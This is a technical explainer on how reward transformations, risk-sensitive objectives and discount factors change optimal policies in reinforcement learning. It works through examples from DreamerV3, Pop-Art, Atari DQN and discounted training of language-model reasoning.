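Suppose a designer applies a strictly increasing function f to a run's return, the sum of its rewards. In a deterministic environment, each sequence of actions leads to a single return, and f keeps these returns in the same order. A policy is optimal exactly when every run it can produce has the highest possible return. Since f doesn't change which runs have the highest return, the set of optimal policies stays the same.

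Taking the square root of each route's total gives 5.48 for Route A and 10 for Route B. If Route B's total were 80 instead of 100, its square root would be 8.94 and it would still lead, but taking the square root of each reward before adding would put Route A ahead.

The ordering of the other policies can still change, because a policy that chooses actions at random makes the return random. Tossing a coin between Route A and Route B returns 65 on average, which is better than a certain 60. After the square root, the coin toss averages 7.74, which is worse than the 7.75 for the certain 60. A designer who expects training to stop short of the optimum therefore can't rely on f to preserve the ranking of policies, even in a task without chance.

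### Which functions survive chance?

The answer comes from utility theory and predates reinforcement learning. Utility theory ranks lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each, by their expected utility. Skalse and colleagues restate John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that every positive affine transformation of the utilities preserves this ranking, and no other transformation does.

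A single tie shows why. A 30% chance of 100, with 0 otherwise, has the same average as a certain 30. A function f that keeps every preference must keep this tie, so

f(30) = 0.3·f(100) + 0.7·f(0).

The same argument applies to any return x between 0 and 100:

f(x) = (x/100)·f(100) + (1 − x/100)·f(0).

This is the equation of a straight line, so f(x) = ax + b, and a must be positive so that larger returns still rank above smaller ones. The square root does not satisfy the first equation, because the left side is 5.48 and the right side is 3.

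Skalse and colleagues extend the result to MDPs by treating each run as an outcome and its return as the utility. They prove that two rewards give the same preferences over all lotteries of runs exactly when they differ by positive scaling and potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state. Rewards can also differ on transitions the agent can never reach. Scaling gives the factor a, and shaping with a starting potential of k subtracts k from every return, which gives the constant b. If the starting potentials differed, returns from different starting states would shift by different amounts.

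Moving reward between the outcomes of an action preserves the ordering of policies but can change these preferences between lotteries over runs. A policy cannot change the Gamble's odds, but a lottery over runs can set them to anything, including a certain loss. For example, if the Gamble pays 35 whether it is won or lost, instead of 70 for a win and 0 for a loss, a losing run becomes better than Route A instead of worse.

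This affects methods that learn a reward from people's comparisons of runs. If people always pick the better run, their choices reveal only the order of the runs. They would prefer winning the Gamble to Route A, and Route A to losing, whether a win was worth 70 or 50. But at 50, the Gamble averages only 25 and Route A is better. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that error-free comparisons don't contain enough information for tasks that involve chance.

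Comparisons in which people sometimes make errors can reveal more about returns than error-free ones. In a common model, the odds of picking the better of two runs are e^(β × difference in return), where β measures how reliable people are. With β = 0.1, people pick the better run 73% of the time when the difference is 10 and 98% of the time when it is 40. With unlimited data, the error rates reveal how far apart the returns are, but only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula.

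### How a square root makes an agent avoid risk

The Gamble's average return of 35 is higher than Route A's 30. If the designer trains on the square root of the return, the Gamble averages √70 / 2 ≈ 4.18 and Route A gives √30 ≈ 5.48, so an agent choosing between the two now takes Route A.

Compared with Route A, winning the Gamble adds 40 points and losing it subtracts 30. On the square-root scale, winning adds only 2.89 and losing subtracts 5.48. The agent therefore acts as if it were averse to risk, although no one designed it to be. It treats the Gamble as equal to a certain 17.5 points, and would prefer it to Route A only if a win were worth more than 120. If the agent maximized the true average, a win worth more than 60 would be enough.

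Every function that flattens as returns grow has this effect, while one that steepens, such as the square, makes the agent seek risk.

Route B remains the best of the three options under any increasing function, because its certain return of 100 is higher than any return from the other two. The mistake matters when Route B is unavailable or the agent hasn't discovered it. Even then, the bound for compressed rewards also applies to whole returns, so with non-zero returns between 30 and 70, the square root guarantees at least √(30/70), or 65%, of the best expected return. The agent gets 30 out of a best expected return of 35, or 86%.

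The choice also depends on how many points the agent already has. With 1,000 points, the square root of the final total is 32.09 for Route A and averages 32.17 for the Gamble, so the agent gambles. It prefers the Gamble whenever it has more than 31.25 points. A policy that depends only on the current state may therefore no longer be optimal, unless the designer includes the running total in the state.

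For the same reason, adding 1,000 to every return does not change the choice on its own, but reverses it if the designer takes the square root afterwards. Multiplying every return by a positive constant before taking the square root does not reverse the choice, because it only multiplies the square roots by another positive constant.

### Compressing the learned value

A neural network that predicts Q-values can become unstable when its targets vary widely in size. Clipping makes the targets smaller by changing the rewards. Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the Q-values instead, using the function

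h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01.

The function h turns 100 into 10.05 and 10,000 into 199. Without the small term εz, the slope of h would approach zero for large values, and its inverse would become arbitrarily steep.

In ordinary Q-learning, the target for an action is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The transformed version, called the transformed Bellman operator, has three steps:

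1. Take the highest stored value in the next state and apply the inverse function h⁻¹, which converts it back to points.
2. Multiply the result by γ and add the reward.
3. Apply h to the sum.

On Route A without discounting, the stored value just before the last payment is h(10) = 2.42. One step earlier, the inverse turns 2.42 back into 10, the reward raises it to 20, and the stored value is h(20) = 3.78. At the start, it is h(30) = 4.87. On Route B, the stored value is h(100) = 10.05 at every step. The algorithm ranks the two routes correctly because it adds rewards in points.

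Pohlen and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to h(Q*), where Q* denotes the optimal Q-values, in two cases. In the first, h multiplies by a positive constant, which is the same as scaling the rewards. In the second, h is any strictly increasing function and the task's transitions and rewards are deterministic. Because h preserves the order of the Q-values in both cases, the agent picks optimal actions.

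The second proof starts from the Bellman equation, Q* = E[r + γ max Q*], where E is the average over possible outcomes. Applying h to both sides gives

h(Q*) = h(E[r + γ max Q*]).

If the stored values are h(Q*), the update first inverts them to recover Q* and then produces

E[h(r + γ max Q*)].

For h(Q*) to be a stable solution, these two expressions must be equal. The first applies h to an average, and the second averages values of h. They are equal if there is only one possible outcome, which is why the argument requires a deterministic task.

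The Gamble has two outcomes. Its stored value should be h(35) = 5.35, which is above Route A's 4.87. The update instead averages the compressed outcomes, which gives half of h(70), or 4.06, so the agent takes Route A. Applying the inverse to 4.06 gives 22.4, not 35. The inverse undoes h for a single number, but it can't recover the true average from an average of compressed numbers.

For tasks with randomness, Pohlen and colleagues prove a weaker result. If γ is below 1/(L × L′), where L and L′ are the maximum slopes of h and its inverse, each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so the estimates converge to a single solution. They warn that this solution might not be h(Q*). For their h, L is 0.51 and L′ is 100, so the condition requires γ to be below about 0.02. They trained with γ = 0.999 and left the discrepancy for future work.

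Learning may still succeed above this limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a deterministic environment, the updates converge for any γ below 1. In the original tests on six Atari games, performance was significantly worse without the transformation. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-Expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same operator to another algorithm, A3C. *Agent57* (2020) also describes using it to make values easier for a network to approximate.

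When outcomes are random, the agent doesn't maximise the average of h applied to the whole return either. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues explain in *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) that each nonlinear update rule defines its own values. For example, an agent that already has 1,000 points would take the Gamble if it maximised the expected square root of its final total. Under the transformed operator, it still takes Route A because the points it already has don't affect its choice.

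In another example, a nonlinear function replaces ordinary discounting. Instead of multiplying a future value v by γ, the agent uses (v + 1)^γ − 1 for positive values. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1, and another has a 10% chance of leading to a state worth 20 and otherwise ends the run. At γ = 0.5, ordinary discounting gives these actions values of 0.5 and 1. The nonlinear function gives them values of 0.41 and 0.36, so the agent switches from the risky action to the certain one.

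### Averaging before compressing

An algorithm can keep small, stable targets and still rank risky options correctly if it averages random outcomes in the original units.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, add a small constant to each Q-value and store the logarithm of the result. Because averaging logarithms underestimates the mean of random returns, they split each update into two steps. The learner first converts its stored estimate back to ordinary units and moves it a small fraction of the way towards the new target. It then converts the result to the logarithmic scale and moves the stored estimate part of the way towards this new value.

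Suppose the estimate for the Gamble is 35 and the fraction is 0.1. A win moves the estimate to 38.5 and a loss moves it to 31.5. The compressing function is almost straight over this short range, so averaging after compression distorts the estimate only slightly. With a square root in place of the logarithm, and very small steps in the second part, the estimate would settle near 34.1, which is high enough for the agent to choose the Gamble over Route A. Without the first part, the estimate would settle at 17.5.

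Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true optimal Q-values if the fraction shrinks to zero during training and the step sizes meet the usual conditions for Q-learning. In a small test task with random moves, the error never came close to zero when they left out the first part. They kept the fraction at 0.1 for their Atari agent, so the proof doesn't strictly cover that agent. Because logarithms aren't defined for negative numbers, they learn separate values for gains and losses, convert both back to ordinary units and subtract the losses from the gains.

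DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined runs, avoids the problem in a different way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, use the function

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

and its inverse, symexp. The network that estimates returns chooses from a fixed list of possible returns, called bins, and gives each one a probability. The bins are the symexp values of evenly spaced numbers from −20 to 20, so they lie close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, which are about 485 million in either direction. The predicted return is the average of the bins in original units, weighted by their probabilities.

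When a return falls between two bins, the training target divides the probability between them so that their average equals the return. Hafner and colleagues call this two-hot encoding. With bins at 0, 10 and 100, for example, a return of 70 puts one third of the probability on 10 and two thirds on 100. A return of 0 puts all of it on 0. Averaging the targets for a win and a loss in the Gamble gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and the predicted return is

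0 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/6 + 100 × 1/3 = 35.

The training loss depends on the bins' probabilities but not on their sizes, so large returns don't cause large updates. The compression changes only the spacing of the bins, and the average is correct.

An earlier version of DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), placed the bins evenly on the compressed scale, averaged them there and then converted the average back. A win in the Gamble becomes ln 71, or 4.26, and a loss becomes 0, for an average of 2.13. Converting this back gives only 7.4 points, compared with 30 for Route A, so the agent wrongly chooses Route A. The later version uses the same pair of functions but preserves the right choice.

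The 2025 article is unclear about how DreamerV3's reward predictor, the network that supplies rewards for imagined runs, is trained. Hafner and colleagues write in one passage that they train it to predict the symlog of the reward with a squared error, and in another that they use the two-hot method. The difference matters if rewards are random, because the squared error would again teach the network an average of compressed values. It would then predict a reward of 7.4 for the Gamble, and averaging the returns correctly later couldn't fix that mistake.

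### When the nonlinear function is the real goal

Sometimes the designer doesn't want the highest expected total. In the board game Go, the player with more points wins, and the size of the margin doesn't matter. Suppose a safe move wins by 1 point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 1. A bold move wins by 30 points 70% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The average margins are 0.9 and 18 points, so an agent trained to maximize the average margin makes the bold move and wins less often. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo on a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

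If the agent could predict its opponent's replies perfectly, training on the margin would be safe, because the move with the largest margin would win whenever a win was possible. But a reward only for winning would be a poor substitute if the margin were the real goal, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer a larger margin.

Winning at Go fits the ordinary MDP model because the final position shows who won. A target such as "score at least 60 points" usually requires including the running total in the state. In the running example, Route B always meets this target, the Gamble meets it half the time and Route A never does. Without Route B, the agent should take the Gamble if the target is 60 points and Route A if it is 20. Some methods for training language models instead transform a success rate. Because that rate is already an average, applying an increasing function to it doesn't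 change the optimal policies on any single question.

A designer can also ask for caution explicitly. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study agents that maximise

(1/θ)·ln E[e^(θG)],

where θ sets the attitude to risk. A negative θ makes the agent avoid risk and a positive θ makes it seek risk. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average. A certain return keeps its value, so Route A is worth 30 for every θ.

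| θ | Value of the Gamble | Choice between the Gamble and Route A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 29.0 | Route A |
| −0.005 | 32.0 | The Gamble |
| 0 (ordinary average) | 35 | The Gamble |
| 0.01 | 41.0 | The Gamble |

Adding a constant to every return raises the value of every policy by that constant, so the agent's choice doesn't depend on the points it already has. But multiplying the rewards by a constant affects its choices in the same way as multiplying θ by that constant. If a designer halves all the rewards to make training more stable, an agent with θ = −0.01 behaves as if θ were −0.005 and takes the Gamble. With the square root, scaling the rewards doesn't change the agent's choices, but adding a constant can.

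Discounting also shrinks later rewards, which gradually makes the agent less sensitive to risk. Suppose the agent chooses between a certain 30 and the Gamble, with θ = −0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9. If it faces this choice immediately, it takes the 30. Two steps later, rewards count 0.81 times as much, which is equivalent to θ = −0.0081. The Gamble is then worth 30.1, so the agent takes it. The best policy can therefore change over time even though the environment stays the same. Pitera and Stettner describe an earlier result that, in a finite task where any state can follow any other, some optimal policy stops changing after a fixed number of steps. From then on, it is also optimal for the ordinary discounted return.

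## Does changing the discount factor change the optimal policy?

Changing the discount factor γ can change the optimal policy. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy switches at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these values, a policy that is optimal with discounting is also optimal without discounting. But that value can be extremely close to 1, and agents often learn better with a lower γ.

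### The running example

Discounting rewards by their delay changes the returns in the running example to 10(1 + γ + γ²) for Route A and 100γ⁴ for Route B. The Gamble's reward arrives immediately, so its expected return stays at 35.

| γ | Route A | Route B | The Gamble | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 35 | The Gamble |
| 0.7 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 35 | The Gamble |
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 41.0 | 35 | Route B |
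| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.6 | 35 | Route B |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 35 | Route B |

An agent choosing only between the two routes switches from Route A to Route B when γ reaches about 0.68. If the Gamble is also available, the agent takes it until γ reaches about 0.77, where 100γ⁴ equals 35. The switching point also depends on the delay. If Route B's payment arrived after 100 steps instead of four, the agent would need a γ of about 0.990 to choose it. After 1,000 steps, it would need a γ of about 0.999.

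Changing the discount factor can reorder the other policies even when the best one stays the same. Suppose a policy takes Route B one time in ten and Route A otherwise. Without discounting, its expected return is 37, which is higher than the Gamble's. At γ = 0.9, its expected return is 31.0, which is lower than the Gamble's, although Route B is still the best option.

### Why there are finitely many switching points

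Under a fixed policy, linear equations link each state's value to the values of the next states. Solving them gives each value as a ratio of polynomials in γ. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a value of 1/(1 − γ).

The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials in γ. Its numerator is zero at only finitely many points, unless the two policies are equally good for every γ. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking can change at only finitely many values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out this argument in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, and it goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962. As Pitera and Stettner put it, the possible values of γ split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

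A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. In a task that always ends within a fixed number of steps, it also maximises the undiscounted total, because returns change smoothly as γ approaches 1. In a continuing task, it maximises the average reward per step. Discounting then only breaks ties, so if two routes have the same total, the agent takes the one that gives the reward earlier.

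The optimal policy can change and then change back as γ rises. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action pays 1 immediately and a second pays 0, then 6, then −8. The second action's return is 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, so the first action is better both below and above that range. They also prove that the better of two policies can switch arbitrarily many times, at any chosen values of γ. Finding the same optimal policy at 0.95 and 0.99 therefore doesn't prove that it is optimal at 0.97 or 0.999.

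Ties also count as switching points. A third action in the same example has a return of exactly 1 at γ = 0.75 and a lower return at every other γ. An agent trained at 0.75 might choose this action, although its undiscounted total is only 0.89. The safe range therefore starts just above 0.75, a boundary that Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor.

### How close to 1 is the last switching point?

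*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can either stay where it is for a tiny reward per step or walk H steps to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Walking is better only if γᴴ exceeds the tiny reward. If that reward is 0.01, γ must exceed 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps, 0.9954 for 1,000 steps and 0.99954 for 10,000.

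A γ just above the threshold may still fail in practice. With a walk of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.9955, walking has a value of 2.44 and staying has a value of 2.22, while the far state has a value of 222. An estimation error of 0.1% of the far state's value is enough to hide the difference between walking and staying. An agent that wrongly stays receives 0.01 per step instead of the 1 per step it would receive in the far state.

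The sharpest general bounds date from October 2026. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, consider tasks with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. They prove that γ is safe if

(1 − γ)/γ < 1/(4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounded down. For a task with three states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, this means any γ above 0.96. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound from 2023 guarantees safety in the same task only when γ is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1.

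The bound still gets very close to 1 as tasks grow, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that this is partly unavoidable. In their hard example, restated here in terms of rewards, an agent can wait and receive 0, or receive −1 for an attempt to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds only if the agent advances n − 1 times in a row, each time with probability 1/M, and a failure sends it back to the start. With ten states and M = 10, the chance of success is one in a billion. Reaching the rewarding state is worth about 1/(1 − γ), so attempts are worthwhile only if γ is within about one billionth of 1. For a task of this size, the general bound guarantees that γ is safe only if it is within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

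Allamigeon and colleagues show that even in some tasks without randomness, the distance between the last switching point and 1 shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. They also cite an older result that allows a smaller γ when the designer cares only about the average reward per step. In a task with 100 states, no randomness and rewards between −1 and 1, a γ within one eight-millionth of 1 is enough for this purpose, while their guarantee for Blackwell optimality requires a γ within about 10⁻³⁰ of 1. The older result doesn't help when every run ends, because every policy then has a long-run average reward of 0.

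Such extreme tasks may be rare. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) add small random changes to the rewards of two-player games without chance. They prove that variants of a standard algorithm then find optimal strategies in a reasonable expected time, even though the worst cases take exponentially long. Their result is about computing time, so it doesn't tell a designer which γ is safe for a particular task. To use the general bounds, a designer also needs the number of states and the precision of the transition probabilities, which designers of large tasks seldom know.

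### An example that seems to fail for every γ

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the policy that maximizes discounted return has the worst possible total reward, however close the discount factor γ is to 1. The agent starts in one state, where at each step it can stay or move to a second state, both for a reward of −1. Staying is never the best choice. From the second state, it can end the run for a reward of −1 or go back to the first state for a reward of γ.

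Ending the run as soon as possible has a discounted return of −1 − γ. Going round the loop forever has a return of

(−1 + γ × γ)/(1 − γ²) = −1,

so the agent prefers the loop for every γ between 0 and 1. Without discounting, each lap loses 1 − γ, and the total falls without limit, while ending the run loses only 2.

The example depends on setting one reward equal to γ, so the task itself changes whenever γ does. Suppose instead that the reward for going back is a fixed number c below 1. The loop's return is then (−1 + γc)/(1 − γ²), and ending the run is better when

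γ² + γ > 1 + c.

At c = 0.9, the agent leaves the loop once γ exceeds about 0.966, and at c = 0.99, once γ exceeds about 0.997. In any finite task, a large enough γ below 1 prevents discounting from leading the agent into an endless losing loop, but no single γ below 1 is large enough for every task.

Yin and colleagues also propose fixing this without raising γ, by giving the terminal state a value of its own. In their example, with γ = 0.9, any terminal value above 1.11 makes the agent end the run. The terminal value adds the same undiscounted amount to every run that ends, so it doesn't change how those runs compare on total reward. But with discounting, it is worth more the earlier the run ends, so setting it too high can make the agent finish too soon.

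### When a lower γ gives a higher score

These results assume that the agent finds the optimal policy for its γ. With limited data, a lower γ can give a better policy even when the policy is scored on undiscounted return. Suppose two actions both lead to a reward of about 1 per step, but the first also gives an extra reward of 1 immediately. At γ = 0.99, each future is worth about 100, so a 2% estimation error is 2 points, enough to outweigh the extra reward. At γ = 0.9, each future is worth about 10, so a 2% error is 0.2 points and the agent chooses correctly.

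*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a low γ as a form of regularisation, meaning a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting noise in its data. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They limit the loss from training with γ and evaluating with a higher discount factor γₑ to the sum of two terms. The first, for estimation error, is proportional to

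1/((1 − γ)²√N),

apart from a slowly changing factor, where N is the size of the dataset. The second, for pursuing the wrong objective, is

(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γₑ))

times the largest possible reward. If γₑ is 0.99, lowering the training γ from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the first term to about a quarter. It raises the second from 0 to 50 times the largest reward, when no return can exceed 100 times that reward. Hu and colleagues note that the second term is usually far larger than the real loss. The best γ is lower when the dataset is small or rarely covers what a good policy would do.

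They also prove that lowering γ has the same effect as pessimism. Multiplying γ by 1 − ε gives the same policy as planning for a world that moves the agent to the worst possible state with probability ε at each step.

*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) tested this trade-off by training agents with PPO on three simulated robot tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps, with γ set to 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Lower γ gave higher undiscounted scores on all three tasks. Without discounting, returns varied much more from run to run, which made the value function hard to learn.

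But γ = 0.99 also made the agent short-sighted, because it discounts a reward of 1 that is a thousand steps away to about 0.00004. Li and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in a task where a robot must visit 15 zones before any of them expires. They compared ordinary PPO with two methods trained without discounting. One was a modified PPO that learns more cautiously where returns vary widely, and the other was a two-level method in which one policy picks the next zone and another steers the robot towards it.

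| Method | Training γ | Return at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO | 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level method | 1 for choosing zones | 0.91 | 21.95 |

PPO has the highest discounted return and the lowest undiscounted return. In one difficult layout, most of its runs went to the nearest zone first and soon failed, while every run of the modified version went straight to the two zones about to expire. The modification gave no extra benefit at γ = 0.99, so its advantage over PPO here probably comes from removing the discount. The two-level method's larger advantage also comes from its hand-designed choice of zones.

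### What actor-critic methods leave out

PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of future return that helps to improve it. To maximise a discounted return, an update for the action taken at step t should be proportional to

γᵗ × Q(s, a) × (the direction that makes the action more likely).

The factor γᵗ is there because a decision at step t affects only rewards at step t or later. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) that practitioners usually drop this factor but still discount the critic's estimates. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.0066 at step 500, so keeping it would almost stop the agent from learning from late decisions.

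Dropping the factor γ^t from the updates matters when one change to the policy affects several states. Suppose a network can't tell step 0 from step 10 and must choose the same action at both. One action earns 1 more than the alternative at step 0 and 2 less at step 10. With γ = 0.9, the discounted difference is 1 − 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.3, so that action is better. Without the factor, the updates add up to 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent learns to avoid the action, which is correct if the score is undiscounted.

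But dropping the factor doesn't remove all discounting. In the running example, the only choice comes at step 0, where γ⁰ is 1, so the update is the same with or without the factor. With a critic discount of 0.6, the agent still takes Route A. The usual update therefore doesn't consistently follow either the discounted or the undiscounted objective, and Zhang and colleagues describe what it does optimise as an open problem.

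Their experiments suggest why practitioners use a discounted critic anyway. On simulated robot tasks with an undiscounted score and a limit of 1,000 steps, they ran PPO with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best value was always below 1, and a value of 1 usually reduced performance. Lower variance was only part of the reason. When they gave a critic with γ = 1 extra samples of what could happen next, which should have reduced the variance, performance fell significantly in four of six tasks. They infer that networks have more difficulty learning useful features for predicting rewards over a longer horizon.

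When the score is discounted, dropping γᵗ can also help the network learn useful features. But keeping the factor worked better in tasks Zhang and colleagues built so that rewards change sign after a certain step, which makes late experience a poor guide to early decisions.

### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

Some designers discount to make the agent finish sooner. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* notes that standard training on human feedback has not used discounting, but that reasoning models may need discounting to keep them from generating text indefinitely.

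In a simulation from *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), accuracy kept rising as a model sampled more answers, but discounted accuracy rose and then fell, so there was a best point to stop.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model uses to reason. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses on average.

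How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy answers correctly 80% of the time using 200 reasoning tokens, and another answers correctly 78% of the time using 100. The first has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.99975. At γ = 0.9997, the model would give up two percentage points of accuracy to use 100 fewer tokens.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting and tested them on mathematics problems.

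| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discounting (%) | Average tokens without → with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 → 91.07 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 → 64.55 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 → 81.07 | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 → 24.75 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 → 19.33 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 → 35.67 | 1,060 → 708 |

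On the first two tests, responses became 13–22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Across four harder tests, Phi-4's responses became 33–43% shorter, and those of the fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, became 14–22% shorter. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 is weak evidence that discounting improves accuracy, because it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

The researchers chose γ after training, reporting the run with the shortest responses among the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. A suitable γ therefore existed for each model, but a designer still has to search for it. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required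 formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports worse performance when the discount factor for correctness was too low. Its explanation is that only the tokens just before the answer then receive much reward, so the model undervalues the earlier steps that made the answer possible. A low discount factor worked well for a penalty on repeated text, because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens responsible. The researchers therefore used a higher discount factor for correctness than for repetition.

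## How did Atari agents come to optimise something other than the game score?

Researchers changed the rewards in Atari games because raw scores made neural networks hard to train. Games differ widely in how many points they award, and clipping the rewards allowed one learning rate to work for all of them. Researchers also discounted later rewards and often treated a lost life as the end of a run, but they still judged the agents by the full score.

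### The DQN set-up

Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, in 2013. The network receives the last four screens of a game and outputs a Q-value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes acts at random. It stores its experiences and applies Q-learning to random samples of them.

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) aimed to create a single agent that could learn many games with the same settings. Training used only the sign of each reward, which limits the size of the errors that drive learning and makes it easier to use the same learning rate in every game. The paper notes that this could hurt performance, because the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. The agent was still evaluated on the unmodified games.

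Later versions usually set γ to 0.99. An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second and the agent normally acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 15 decisions per second. At γ = 0.99, a reward 12 seconds away counts for about 16% of its value, and one 30 seconds away for about 1%.

Many agents also learned as if the game ended whenever they lost a life. *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) lists this among the settings of Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combined several improvements to DQN.

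| | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1, 0 or +1 | Change in the game score |
| Discount factor | Usually 0.99 | 1 |
| End of a run | Often the loss of a life | End of the game, or a time limit |

The mismatch didn't prevent good play. The 2013 agent scored higher than an expert human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

### Why raw rewards were hard to learn from

In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much reward size affects a network's updates. The update to the network's last layer is proportional to the prediction error, so it doubles when the rewards double. The update to the earlier layers is proportional to the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Those weights also have to double to predict returns twice as large, so the update quadruples. If one game's rewards are 100 times larger than another's, the updates to the earlier layers can be 10,000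 times larger.

They then trained agents on 57 games and recorded the typical size of the gradient, which determines the update, in each game. With raw rewards, the sizes for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any single learning rate was far too small for some games or far too large for others. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude. The remaining variation is probably because some games give rewards much more often than others.

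Their own method, Pop-Art, reduced the range to less than two orders of magnitude without clipping. It subtracts a running average from each learning target and divides the result by a running estimate of the standard deviation. When these estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, measured in points, stay the same. For example, if the standard deviation doubles, the last layer's weights halve.

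Pop-Art applies this change to the whole target, so the change is a positive affine transformation of the return. It preserves the ordering of policies, so the agent still maximises the discounted raw score.

### Clipped and unclipped agents on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, with the same algorithm using Pop-Art instead of clipping. After 200 million frames of training, they tested the best agent for each game on 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. They normalised the scores so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%.

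The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%. Scores on individual games changed by far more than the median.

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Unclipped with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
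| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |

The comparison shows that an agent can perform about as well overall without clipping. It doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the learning algorithm changed too. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play. It probably failed to learn, since an agent that successfully maximised its discounted points would be unlikely to score so low. Some of the gains in other games may come from Pop-Art's more even updates rather than from removing clipping. Training a Pop-Art agent on clipped rewards would have helped to separate the two effects.

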